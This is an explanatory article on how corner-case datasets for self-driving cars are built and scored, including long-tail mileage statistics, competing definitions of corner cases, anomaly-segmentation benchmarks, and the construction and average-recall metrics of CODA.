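# Testing self-driving cars on rare events: how corner-case datasets are built and what they measure

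## What is the long tail of driving, and what counts as a corner case?

A self-driving car is driven by software for all or part of a journey. Developers test these cars mostly on ordinary traffic, which fills most recordings, but much of the remaining danger lies in events that are each very rare. To study those events, researchers build corner-case datasets, which are test sets of rare objects and situations used to score driving systems.

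The vehicle under test is called the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the other road users in a scene. Its software does several jobs in sequence. Perception uses signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to find and identify what is around the vehicle. Prediction estimates where the other road users will go next. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and a control system turns these into steering, braking and acceleration. Some developers replace most of this chain with an end-to-end model, a single model that turns sensor data directly into a planned path. Other systems fall in between. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, a few large models propose a path and a separate onboard system checks it against physical limits and traffic law, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous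 Miles* (2026).

Tests of these systems are either open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system plans a path from a recording, and testers score the plan against that recording. The plan has no effect on the scene, so even if the system would have braked, the car behind it still moves as it did in the recording. In a closed-loop test, which can be run in a simulator or on a real road, the system's actions change what happens next. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, and gives the example of a vehicle that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. Whether braking hard is a good response depends on how the traffic behind reacts, which testers can't learn from a recording in which nobody braked.

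Three events will serve as examples of what falls outside ordinary traffic: a deer walks onto a country road, a piece of cargo slides off a truck and lands in the lane, and a driver cuts into the ego vehicle's lane a few metres ahead of it. The deer is a problem for perception, which may have been trained on few deer, and for prediction, because deer do not keep to lanes. Perception must detect the cargo even though it has no standard shape, and the planner must decide whether to brake, swerve or drive over it. The car that cuts in is ordinary and should be easy to detect, but predicting its move and reacting within a second or two is difficult.

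The long tail of driving is the very many kinds of event that are each rare for any one vehicle but together make up a real share of the risk. The name comes from a graph that ranks kinds of event from most to least frequent, where the rare ones form a low strip stretching far to the right. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes the tail as hay hidden in a much larger haystack. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, writing for Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology, reject the usual comparison with a needle in a haystack because the rare events are so numerous.

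### Why ordinary miles say little about rare events

A short calculation shows how weak the evidence from uneventful driving is. Suppose that an event has the same chance p of occurring in each of n independent trials, such as miles driven. The chance of seeing no event at all is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen none wants to know how large p could still be. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

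(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, for example, after 10 million miles without a death, the true rate could still be as high as 3 deaths in 10 million miles, or 30 per 100 million. Human drivers in the United States have a far lower death rate.

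In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. They used the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013 as their benchmark, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They write the equation above as C = 1 − R^n, where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure. Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles, all of which would have to be driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

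That figure is a lower limit because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same hundred cars. More frequent events take far fewer miles to study. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would match the human rate.

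When RAND published these numbers, Google's test fleet, from which Waymo grew, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. In August 2026 Waymo reported more than 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving, still short of 275 million. If nobody had died in those miles, which Waymo did not claim, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles, somewhat above the human rate. A single death raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and the distance required to about 435 million miles. The comparison is also rough because the formula assumes an unchanging system, but companies keep revising their software, and because the human benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, including motorcycles.

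Waymo now reports millions of miles a week, so it will probably cover the missing distance within months. Its mileage will then start to provide some evidence about the average fatality rate, but much less about any one kind of rare event. Suppose one kind of falling cargo appears once in 50 million miles. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles will have met it about four times. Even if the vehicles coped all four times, we could not, at the same 95% confidence level, rule out a failure rate of just over one half.

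How much this matters depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles, so they see about a thousand surprises. In the first world there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The developers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Nearly all the surprises in the test are of different kinds, so the developers see about 1% of the kinds that exist. If they fix every one perfectly, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. The surprise rates in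 the two worlds differ only after the fixes are made. The numbers are invented, and Koopman put a question mark after the suggestion that the real world has such a heavy tail.

Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), complain that people use the phrase "long-tail challenge" loosely and without a formal definition. In their view, the problem is hard because safety-critical events are rare in a space of very many variables, such as the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of each person nearby. They don't consider it essential whether the distribution is long-tailed. For example, if five conditions each hold on one mile in twenty, independently of one another, all five coincide on one mile in 3.2 million, although none of them is remarkable alone. Liu and Feng also prove a theorem about how such rarity weakens the signal a model learns from.

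They are right about the question RAND asked, because only the total failure rate enters the rule of three, however that rate divides among kinds of event. But the shape of the tail does seem to matter for finding and repairing failures. Koopman's two worlds have the same total rate and very different prospects. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, reach a similar result for training. They study a small network on artificial data in which the r-th most frequent rare example has a probability proportional to 1/r^β, so a smaller β means a heavier tail. With β = 2, the error falls no faster than the fourth root of the amount of data. With β = 1.25, it falls no faster than the tenth root, and a hundredfold improvement would take about 10^20 times as much data. Real driving models are far more complicated than this network, and Mobileye offers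 a product as the remedy, so the exponents are best read as an illustration. The finding that learning depends on the tail's weight is harder to dismiss, and it is more compatible with Liu and Feng's point about rarity than either pair of authors suggests.

### Rarity, danger and difficulty

Some of the disagreement about corner cases comes from running three different properties together. They are easiest to separate in a formula. For any kind of event, the expected harm per mile is roughly

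risk = f × q × s

where f is the natural frequency of the event in ordinary driving, q is the chance that a given system handles it badly, and s is the harm that follows when it does. Rarity is a small f, difficulty a large q and danger a large s. The total risk is the sum over all kinds of event, and the long tail consists of the many terms with a small f.

The three properties vary independently. Overtaking a cyclist on a narrow street is dangerous, but it is familiar to every driver and appears in every driving dataset. An aeroplane crossing the camera's view is unusual and harmless. School buses are common, yet Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), lists them among the things driverless taxis have had trouble with. He also recalls an early perception system that struggled to detect people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because common items such as yellow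 raincoats were rare in its training data, which contained no rain or construction zones.

Frequency depends on the place, since snow is rare in some cities and common all winter in others. Danger depends on speed and position. Difficulty depends on the model, and a case that is difficult for one version may not be difficult for the next. A corner-case test set gives an estimate of q for the events in it, but estimating risk also requires values of f and s from other sources.

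### Competing definitions

Neither "corner case" nor "edge case" has an agreed definition. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports one proposal for distinguishing them. Under this proposal, an edge case has a single parameter at an extreme value, such as very poor visibility, while a corner case combines values that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and a sudden stop ahead. According to the survey, authors use the two terms interchangeably in practice.

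The simplest definitions rely on frequency. Waymo's dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025) consists of driving segments from situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. A threshold like this is clear, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a situation is. Rahmani and colleagues doubt that one threshold could work for everyone, because what counts as rare depends on the system and where it operates.

*Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt at a more selective definition. It defines a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aeroplane in the sky doesn't count because it is irrelevant to driving, and a pedestrian behaving wildly far from the vehicle's path doesn't count because the location is irrelevant. The definition also excludes sudden, critical events that the system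 can predict, on the assumption that the system will deal with them. That assumption is optimistic, because a vehicle may predict a collision and have no room left to avoid it.

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition and sorts corner cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect. Pixel-level cases are problems with the image itself, such as glare or a leaf on the windscreen. Domain-level cases are changes in the whole setting, such as snow or driving on the left. Object-level cases are unfamiliar objects, such as a bear in a residential street. Scene-level cases are known objects in unusual places or quantities, such as a fallen tree in the road. Scenario-level cases unfold over time and are classified by whether they are dangerous and whether they are new to the system. Overtaking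 a cyclist is "risky" because it is dangerous but known. Crossing a railway line with its gates open is "novel" if the system has never encountered one, but it is harmless. A car that changes lane without signalling and forces the self-driving car to brake hard is "anomalous", meaning both unknown and dangerous. Under this scheme, the deer, the fallen cargo and the cut-in from the start of the section can belong to three different levels.

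Corner-case datasets need a rule that annotators can apply. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a collection of unusual road objects drawn from existing recordings, uses two criteria. The first is risk, meaning that the object blocks, or is about to block, a possible path of the vehicle. Static things off the road, such as trees and buildings, do not qualify. The second is novelty, meaning that the object lies outside the common classes of driving datasets or is a strange instance of one of them. A novel object in this sense need not be rare on real roads. Most of the corner cases in CODA are traffic cones and barriers.

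*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 20-second clips mined from the logs of the self-driving company Motional, instead uses a criterion based on the ego vehicle's behaviour. An unusual element must clearly change that behaviour, for example by making the vehicle brake, yield or change lane. An animal or obstacle that the vehicle just passes does not count, however odd it is. The procedure assesses safety and rarity separately, then gives each clip a single score from 1 to 10, based mainly on the effect on behaviour and secondarily on rarity. Huang, Liu and colleagues warn that the distribution of these scores does not reflect how often the events naturally occur.

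This criterion removes many unusual but harmless scenes. It also depends on the vehicle in the recording reacting to the hazard. If that vehicle drove past a child at the kerb without slowing, the clip could receive a low score, even though testers would want to find that failure to react.

The remaining definitions are based on the model. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) includes a category of "method-layer" corner cases, which arise where a model reaches its limits, for instance because its training data were incomplete. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) base their whole definition on this idea. An observation x with label y is a corner case if and only if its probability under the training data is close to zero. They object to definitions by example because these ignore what a model has learned.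 They point out that one earlier work lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems that can drive without constant supervision operate only in traffic jams. Their own definition doesn't take danger into account, so a harmless novelty is a corner case, while a child running out from behind a parked car may not be if the training data contain enough such scenes.

Koopman's recent definition is close to this one. He calls anything under-represented in training data an edge case, even if it is common on the road. He adds that if a vehicle without faulty equipment makes a mistake, it has by definition met an edge case. This definition prevents anyone from excusing an embarrassing failure as just a rare event. But it also makes it impossible to say in advance which events are edge cases, so it is little help in choosing what to put in a test set.

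Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) focuses on reproducible failures rather than "black swans", which are combinations of rare conditions so unlikely to repeat that no one could realistically train against them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate reproducible failures with a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing the traffic. Even if a system fails every time it meets this scene, its average error barely rises, because the scene is so rare. They therefore propose training to reduce the loss in the worst scenario rather than the average loss over all driving. In symbols, the quantity to reduce is max over s of E[loss in s], where s is a scenario that can be described in words and E is the average over many variations of it. A failure counts as reproducible if the loss on those variations is clearly worse than the overall loss.

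Whether this works for the whole tail depends on whether its scenarios can all be listed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua believe they can, given a tool that can name them. Koopman thinks the number of edge cases is, for practical purposes, infinite. If he is right, much of the risk comes from events that will each look like a black swan when they happen, and setting them aside does not make the road safer.

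### One cardboard box under each definition

A cardboard box lies at the roadside. Later, a similar box lies in the lane. The definitions sort the two scenes as follows.

| Definition | Box at the roadside | Box in the lane |
|---|---|---|
| *WOD-E2E* | Only if such scenes occur less than 0.03% of the time | The same test |
| Bolte and colleagues | No, the location is not relevant | Yes if the system could not predict it, as when it drops off a truck |
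| Breitenstein and colleagues | No, for the same reason, although an unfamiliar object would otherwise fit the object level | Object level if the model does not know boxes, scene level if it knows them but not in this place, scenario level if the box falls in front of the vehicle |
| Li and colleagues | No, a static object off the road blocks nothing | Yes, it blocks the path and is not of a common class |
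| Huang and colleagues | No, unless the vehicle slows down or moves over for it | Yes if the vehicle brakes or steers around it, no if it drives on unchanged |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Yes if the training data contain nothing like it | The same test |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Yes if the model errs over many such scenes, for instance by braking for no reason | Yes if the model misses such boxes again and again, no if one odd image misled it |

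Only Li and colleagues' definition gives a definite answer both times, first no and then yes. To apply the others, we would need to know how often such boxes appear, how this one got there, what the vehicle did, or what the model had learned from. The definition a detector implements can also differ from the written one. Bolte and colleagues' detector bases its score on the error in predicting the next video frame. It counts errors only within eight mobile classes (people, riders and six kinds of vehicle) and gives more weight to those lower in the image, as a stand-in for closeness. A cardboard box is not in any of these classes, so it would add nothing to the score, even directly in front of the bumper, unless the software mistook it for a car or a person.

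The definitions also differ on when something stops being a corner case. Suppose a developer adds several thousand pictures of boxes to the training data, and the new model detects every box it encounters. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, the added training data mean that a box in the lane is no longer a corner case. Under CODA's criteria, it remains one as long as the list of common classes stays the same. Retraining doesn't change how rare such boxes are or how much damage hitting one would do.

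## How are test sets of animals, debris and other unexpected objects built, and how do detectors score on them?

Perception software learns a fixed list of classes from labelled pictures. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of streets in European cities, has 19 classes for evaluation, such as road, car, person and bicycle. A model trained on it gives every pixel one of these 19 labels, so it cannot label a deer correctly. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a model that labels a tiger as a person with high confidence.

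To measure these failures, researchers need many pictures of objects outside the detector's list of classes, but ordinary recordings contain few. They have tried several methods, each of which biases the test differently: staging the objects, pasting them into photographs, drawing them with computer graphics, treating familiar classes as unknown, and collecting pictures from the web.

### Where the unexpected objects come from

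The most direct method is to put objects on a road and film them. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) did this for *Lost and Found*, with 37 kinds of obstacle, including a pallet and a football, in 13 street settings. They used a stereo camera and labelled every tenth frame, which gave 2,104 labelled frames from 112 sequences. The light, shadows and perspective in the images are real. The team also kept nine of the test objects out of the training set.

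The bias comes from what people can carry and where they can safely leave it. Blum and colleagues describe the settings as small residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks. There is no cargo on a motorway, which a fast car must detect from much farther away. Pinggera and colleagues also exclude objects lower than 5 cm from their results because they treat them as harmless. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that the labels wrongly count children and bicycles as unexpected objects, although Cityscapes contains both.

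Blum and colleagues built their Static set by cutting objects out of Pascal VOC, a general photo collection, and pasting them into street images from Cityscapes. The objects include cows, sheep, boats, sofas and eight other kinds. The set has 1,000 hidden test images and 30 public ones. Software picks each object's size and position at random, but mammals are more likely to land in the lower half of the image and birds in the upper half.

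Pasting objects into images takes little work and gives exact labels, but a cow may end up in front of a roof, and its edges or lighting may show that it was pasted. Blum and colleagues therefore relabelled 375 images from Lost and Found, without the children and bicycles, so that testers could check whether a method detects objects or only traces of the pasting. They also made a Web set, to be renewed every three months with new objects found online, so that nobody could train for it.

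StreetHazards (2019) uses computer graphics for both the streets and the unexpected objects. Li and colleagues, who built CODA, list it as having 1,500 scenes and roughly 1,500 objects. The software that draws the scenes can label each pixel with the object it belongs to, and nobody has to put real animals in traffic. But a model trained on camera images may score low because of the unfamiliar object or because the whole scene looks unfamiliar. Chan and colleagues object that synthetic images are neither realistic nor representative of what happens on roads.

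BDD-Anomaly reuses images from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images, and treats a few of its classes as unknown. Developers train a model without those classes and then test whether it detects them. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) describes two versions in use. One withholds trains, motorcycles and bicycles, and the other withholds only trains and motorcycles. Published sizes therefore differ. Li and colleagues list 361 scenes with two unknown classes, while Chan and colleagues count 810 test images with three. The images are real and include snow, rain and night. However, motorcycles are ordinary road users that no developer would leave out of the training data, so the test measures how a model handles an artificial gap in its training data.

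For the main track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues collected 100 pictures from the web, each of a different scene. Together they contain 26 kinds of object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, and they vary far more than images from a few staged drives. But people tend to photograph and upload striking things, and the objects in these pictures are large. The average labelled region covers 4.1% of the image, about fifty times the share in the Lost and Found test images. A second track has 327 images of obstacles on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The team took most of these photos itself, in Germany and Switzerland. In this track only the road area is scored, and any object on it counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known. The labels of both tracks are private, so entrants submit their predictions to a server.

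More recent datasets address some of these biases. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises the older sets for their narrow range of scenes and introduces a dataset with varied weather. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 real scenes, by day and night and in rain and snow, to test detectors that use several sensors to locate unknown objects in three dimensions. They report that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current 3D perception.

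### How the scores work

Most of these datasets test anomaly segmentation, which means deciding for every pixel whether it belongs to an object outside the known classes. A method gives each pixel an anomaly score, and a threshold turns the scores into decisions. Let TP be the number of anomalous pixels above the threshold, FN the number of anomalous pixels below it, and FP the number of normal pixels above it. Then

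precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalous pixels found. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) combines the two over all thresholds. If P_k and R_k are precision and recall after the k-th step down,

AP = Σ (R_k − R_(k−1)) × P_k

which is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A perfect ranking of the pixels gives 100%. A random ranking gives roughly the share of anomalous pixels in the set, which is about 14% for the web pictures of SegmentMeIfYouCan and 0.3% for its road obstacles. The same AP can therefore mean very different things on two datasets.

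The second common score is the false-positive rate at 95% recall, or FPR95. Testers lower the threshold until the method has found 95% of the anomalous pixels, then measure the share of normal pixels it has also flagged. Blum and colleagues added this score because safe driving requires high recall. Unlike AP, it does not depend on how common the anomalies are.

This independence makes FPR95 easy to misread. *ReinSeg* (2026), which presents a method for finding unknown objects in lidar data, uses a test set of 193,879,969 points, of which 87,499 are anomalous. On this set, a method with an FPR95 of 1% would correctly flag about 83,000 points and wrongly flag about 1.9 million, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. *ReinSeg* therefore gives the number of normal points wrongly flagged as well as the percentage.

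Both scores are calculated over pixels, so one cow close to the camera can outweigh dozens of distant boxes. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions. Of the methods they tested in 2021, the best on the web pictures had an AP of 85.5%. When they required an overlap of more than half, that method found 147 of the 262 anomalous regions and raised 421 false alarms.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

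In 2021, the simplest method, which treats low confidence in the predicted class as a sign of an anomaly, had an AP of 28.0% on the web pictures and 15.7% on the road obstacles. The best method had about 85% on both. In July 2026, *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reported 96.6% on the web pictures, barely above the 96.3% of UNO, a method from 2024. In September, *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reported 95.5% on the road obstacles, with an FPR95 of 0.04%. At 95% recall, about seven in eight of the pixels it flags would be correct, compared with about one in four for the best method of 2021, which had an FPR95 of 0.8%.

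The pasted objects in Fishyscapes are often easier to detect than the real ones. Mu and colleagues list Mask2Anomaly, a method from 2023, at 95.2% AP on the Static set and 46.0% on the relabelled Lost and Found images. UNO scores 95.8% and 74.8%. Mu and colleagues argue that training on pasted objects teaches models to look for odd textures instead of objects in the wrong place. A traffic cone, for example, looks normal anywhere but is dangerous in the lane. To counter this, they made more than 6,000 training images by moving background objects from Cityscapes pictures onto the road.

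Their own results support the argument only in part. LARAD scored 98.0% on the Static set but 77.8% on the Lost and Found images, and Mu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the very small objects there. Object size could also explain much of the gap for the other methods, because anomalous pixels are about ten times as common in the Static set. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a much smaller gap, with 95.3% on the Static set and 93.1% on Lost and Found.

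Published figures also conflict. For PixOOD on the Lost and Found images, Mu and colleagues list an AP of 93.6%, while Delić and colleagues list 40.6%, or 73.1% after adding their own post-processing. The two papers cite different versions of PixOOD, from 2026 and 2024, which may explain part of the gap. A ranking compiled from several papers is less reliable than one from a single server with hidden labels.

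Scores near 96% would suggest that the problem is almost solved, but the same methods do much worse elsewhere. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) introduced ISSU, a larger benchmark with its own training images and separate tests on single images and on sequences. Delić and colleagues report results for anomalies in the single images, using models trained on Cityscapes:

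| Method | AP, web pictures of SegmentMeIfYouCan | FPR95 | AP, ISSU single images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAM | 93.8% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 95.4% |
| UNO | 96.3% | 2.0% | 55.5% | 92.9% |
| RbA | 94.5% | 4.6% | 56.4% | 80.7% |
| PixOOD | 68.9% | 54.3% | 11.4% | 73.7% |
| SAFe | 95.9% | 4.1% | 32.1% | 16.9% |

A smaller share of anomalous pixels could partly explain the fall in AP, but not the rise in FPR95. To find 95% of the anomalous pixels in ISSU, UNO has to flag almost the whole image. The comparison is slightly uneven because SegmentMeIfYouCan lets entrants choose their training data, so the detector versions tested there may differ from those tested on ISSU.

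Much of the error seems to come from unfamiliar streets rather than the objects. When RbA was trained on images from ISSU's own training set, its FPR95 fell from 80.7% to 3.9% and its AP rose from 56.4% to 79.1%. A model trained only on European cities apparently gives ordinary things elsewhere anomaly scores almost as high as those of real anomalies. This is fairly good news for developers, because ordinary pictures of a new region are much easier to collect than pictures of rare objects. It also means a high score in one region is weak evidence that a detector will work well in another.

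A stricter test requires detectors to separate individual objects. The OoDIS benchmark adds object labels to the SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes images for this purpose. According to its *Leaderboard*, which gives a deer or a cardboard box in the road as typical anomalies, a planner or tracking system needs the boundaries between objects. Delić and colleagues' method scores highest among those they compare, with an average precision (AP) of 41.7% for road obstacles and 17.7% for the web pictures. Its corresponding pixel scores are 95.5% and 95.9%. A method can label nearly all the right pixels and still merge two animals into one or split one into three.

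Slow processing is another obstacle. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a professional graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 107 metres in that time. Mu and colleagues designed LARAD as a single model partly to avoid such delays. A method that leads these benchmarks may therefore be unusable in a car, and Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system for the road.

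### How CODA found 1,500 scenes

CODA tests object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object. Li and colleagues wanted real corner cases that a car had met by chance, so they searched existing recordings. Most came from ONCE, a Chinese dataset of about one million scenes, each a single moment recorded by camera and lidar. Searching them all by hand would have been very slow, so the team built a filter that needs no labels.

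The filter starts with the lidar points, because a solid object reflects laser light whether or not it belongs to a named category. It first removes the points at ground level, which also removes small things such as tin cans and twigs. It then groups the remaining points into objects by comparing neighbouring beams. For each pair, it measures the angle between the longer beam and the line joining the two points. If both points lie on the same surface facing the sensor, this line runs across the beam and the angle is large. If one point lies well behind the other, the line runs almost along the beam and the angle is small.

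Suppose two beams are 0.2 degrees apart and one hits something 20 metres away. If the other also travels 20 metres, the points they hit are 7 centimetres apart, and the angle between the beams and the line joining those points is close to 90 degrees. If the second beam travels 22 metres instead, the angle is about 2 degrees. With a threshold of 8 degrees, one of the values Li and colleagues tried, the filter would join the first pair of points and separate the second.

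It then projects each group onto the camera image and draws a box around it, leaving out groups that are very small or far away. Most boxes at this stage contain trees, walls or parked cars. A segmentation model trained on Cityscapes marks background such as buildings, fences, poles and vegetation, and the filter discards boxes that mostly overlap with this background.

The last automatic step removes objects that an existing detector recognises. Li and colleagues used a detector trained on millions of private driving scenes similar to those in ONCE, and deleted every box that overlapped enough with a car, pedestrian or other common object it had found. Common objects that the detector missed stay in, so the filter keeps some difficult cars and cyclists along with the dogs and cones, but this also makes the dataset depend on the weaknesses of one detector.

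About a tenth of the original million scenes passed the filter. The team inspected these and kept 1,057. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to suggest a class for each object. Annotators then corrected the classes and boxes and added objects the filter had missed, and two other annotators checked each person's work.

KITTI, recorded in a German city, and the Singapore recordings in nuScenes were small enough to search without the filter. Both already had labels for uncommon objects, which the team used to choose 309 scenes from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes by hand. The finished set has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects in 34 classes. Three-quarters of the scenes are in clear weather, 4% are in rain and 9% are at night. Li and colleagues later announced an extension with 8,711 more scenes and over 28,000 objects.

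The filter proposed 1,522 boxes in the selected ONCE scenes, while the finished labels contain 4,413, so annotators must have added about two in three. Li and colleagues also tested the filter as a detector on the KITTI scenes, which it had not helped to choose. When they required an overlap of one half, it found 45% of the large objects and 24% of the medium-sized ones, compared with 22% and 9% for the best of the other methods. The filter probably missed many ONCE scenes that the team would have wanted, so the share of scenes selected, one in a thousand, doesn't measure how often corner cases occur.

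The filter is likely to remove some kinds of objects. Removing the ground points may also remove a flat sheet of metal. If the segmentation model labels an animal as vegetation, or the detector labels it as a pedestrian, the filter deletes it. Annotators see such objects only if something else in the same scene passes the filter.

### What the detectors scored, and why recall

CODA's main score is average recall (AR), which depends on how well the predicted boxes fit. The fit of two boxes is their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. In the usual method, testers calculate recall at ten thresholds of IoU, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and take the mean:

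AR = (recall at 0.50 + recall at 0.55 + … + recall at 0.95) / 10

A box with an IoU of 0.62 counts as a detection at the three lowest thresholds and as a miss at the other seven. A detector that located every object, but always with an IoU of 0.62, would therefore have an AR of only 30%.

Li and colleagues do not use precision because CODA's annotators deliberately marked only the corner cases. A correct box around an ordinary car would therefore count as a false alarm. If an image contains four corner cases and twenty ordinary objects, a detector that finds all 24 has a recall of 100% but a precision of 17%.

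Recall does not penalise extra boxes, so CODA's score does not account for false alarms, though a car that brakes for every one is dangerous too. RetinaNet, one of the detectors tested, drew 86 boxes per image on average and had an average recall of 11.9%, while Cascade R-CNN drew 21 and had 8.3%. When Li and colleagues allowed only ten boxes per image, the two were nearly equal, at 5.4% and 5.5%.

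The main score also ignores the label on the box, because Li and colleagues consider detecting an obstacle more important than classifying it correctly. If a detector draws a good box around a dog but labels it a pedestrian, the dog still counts as found.

Even so, the results were poor. The best detector, a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, reached an AR of 12.8%. At the most lenient threshold it found 23.2% of the objects. Cascade R-CNN had scored 51.6% on test images from SODA10M, the Chinese driving dataset it was trained on, and fell to 8.3% on CODA. (How these results rank against ordinary accuracy is a subject for a later section.)

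Li and colleagues also tested ORE, an "open-world" detector designed to mark unfamiliar objects as unknown. According to the appendix, they used all of CODA to calibrate how ORE identifies unknown objects, which gave it an unusual advantage. Even so, its AR was 8.3%, and only 3.4% for objects outside the common classes. In a separate experiment, they gave two detectors one labelled example of each of the 34 classes, and the better one reached 6.7%.

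### What the fall from 51.6% to 8.3% measures

Much of this fall comes from the list of classes the detector was trained on rather than a loss of ability. SODA10M has six classes (pedestrian, cyclist, car, truck, tram and tricycle), and more than 90% of the objects in CODA belong to none of them. Suppose a detector found CODA's objects from those six classes as well as it finds objects in its own test images, with an AR of 51.6%, and ignored everything else, as it was trained to. Its AR on CODA would be no higher than about 5%. Cascade R-CNN scored 8.3%, so it must have drawn boxes around some objects outside those classes.

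We can separate the two causes by looking only at the common classes, where Cascade R-CNN had an AR of 27.2%, down from 51.6%. Missing classes cannot explain this 24-point fall, so the detector did generalise poorly. The remaining 19 points, from 27.2% to 8.3%, come from adding objects outside the list. By this rough division, a little over half the total fall reflects worse performance on familiar classes. All the detectors scored between 18.5% and 34.6% on the common classes.

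Generalisation does not fully explain even that half, because the search favoured common objects that another detector had missed, which should make them harder than average. The sample is also small, at fewer than 600 common objects. For small common objects, every reported recall is a multiple of 10%, which is what ten thresholds would give if the dataset contained only one such object.

A longer list of classes helps. Of the three training datasets that Li and colleagues compared, BDD100K has the most classes, and detectors trained on it did best on unusual objects. Locating unusual objects is also hard. Many detectors contain a region proposal network, which suggests where objects might be before another part of the model names them. Li and colleagues tested these networks on their own, and they scored at most 10.6%. The networks don't name objects, but they are trained on the same labels,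 so they learn to ignore an unlabelled cone as background.

CODA contains many cones and barriers, and every object has equal weight in the score, so a row of ten cones counts ten times as much as one dog. A developer who added cones and barriers to the training labels could probably raise the AR considerably without making the system any better at detecting animals or fallen cargo. That might still be worthwhile, because driving into a construction site is dangerous. But the overall AR is a poor measure of how well a system detects deer or cardboard boxes. Measuring that would require a separate score for each class, based on far more examples than some classes have.

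### Detectors that accept any class name

Open-vocabulary detectors, available since 2022, are a more general remedy for short class lists. They learn from pictures with text and accept any class name as input, so they can search for "traffic cone" or "deer" without retraining. This alone should remove part of the older detectors' handicap on CODA. But someone must still supply the names, and it is impossible to list every object that might fall off a truck.

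The anomaly-segmentation method VL4AD compares image regions with a prepared set of words. In Delić and colleagues' comparison, its AP is 92.9% on the web pictures but only 78.7% on the road obstacles, well below methods that use no text. Delić and colleagues consider its hand-made list of concepts a weakness. *OoDDINO* describes an anomaly-segmentation method that uses Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector. Mu and colleagues list this method at 94.5% on the road obstacles but 85.6% on the web pictures.

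Text features seem to help an otherwise similar model. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) builds on Mask2Anomaly and reports an AP 6.4 points higher on the web pictures.

SAFe, a method by Delić and colleagues, uses text prompts that name ordinary things instead of unusual ones. It first learns which image features are typical of each Cityscapes class and gives a high anomaly score to anything unlikely under all of them. It then uses SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a text describes, to find "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and removes any alarms there, such as a false alarm caused by a drawing on the road. The list of prompts is short and easy to complete, but mistakes can be serious. If SAM3 includes a flat piece of debris in "road", SAFe gives the debris the lowest anomaly score in the image.

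These newer models also change what "unknown" means. SAFe builds on DINOv3, which was trained on a huge general collection of images that very likely included deer, sofas and pallets. Such objects are unknown only because Cityscapes has no label for them. The broader training is an advantage on the road, but it makes the older test sets less suitable for measuring how a system reacts to something truly new.

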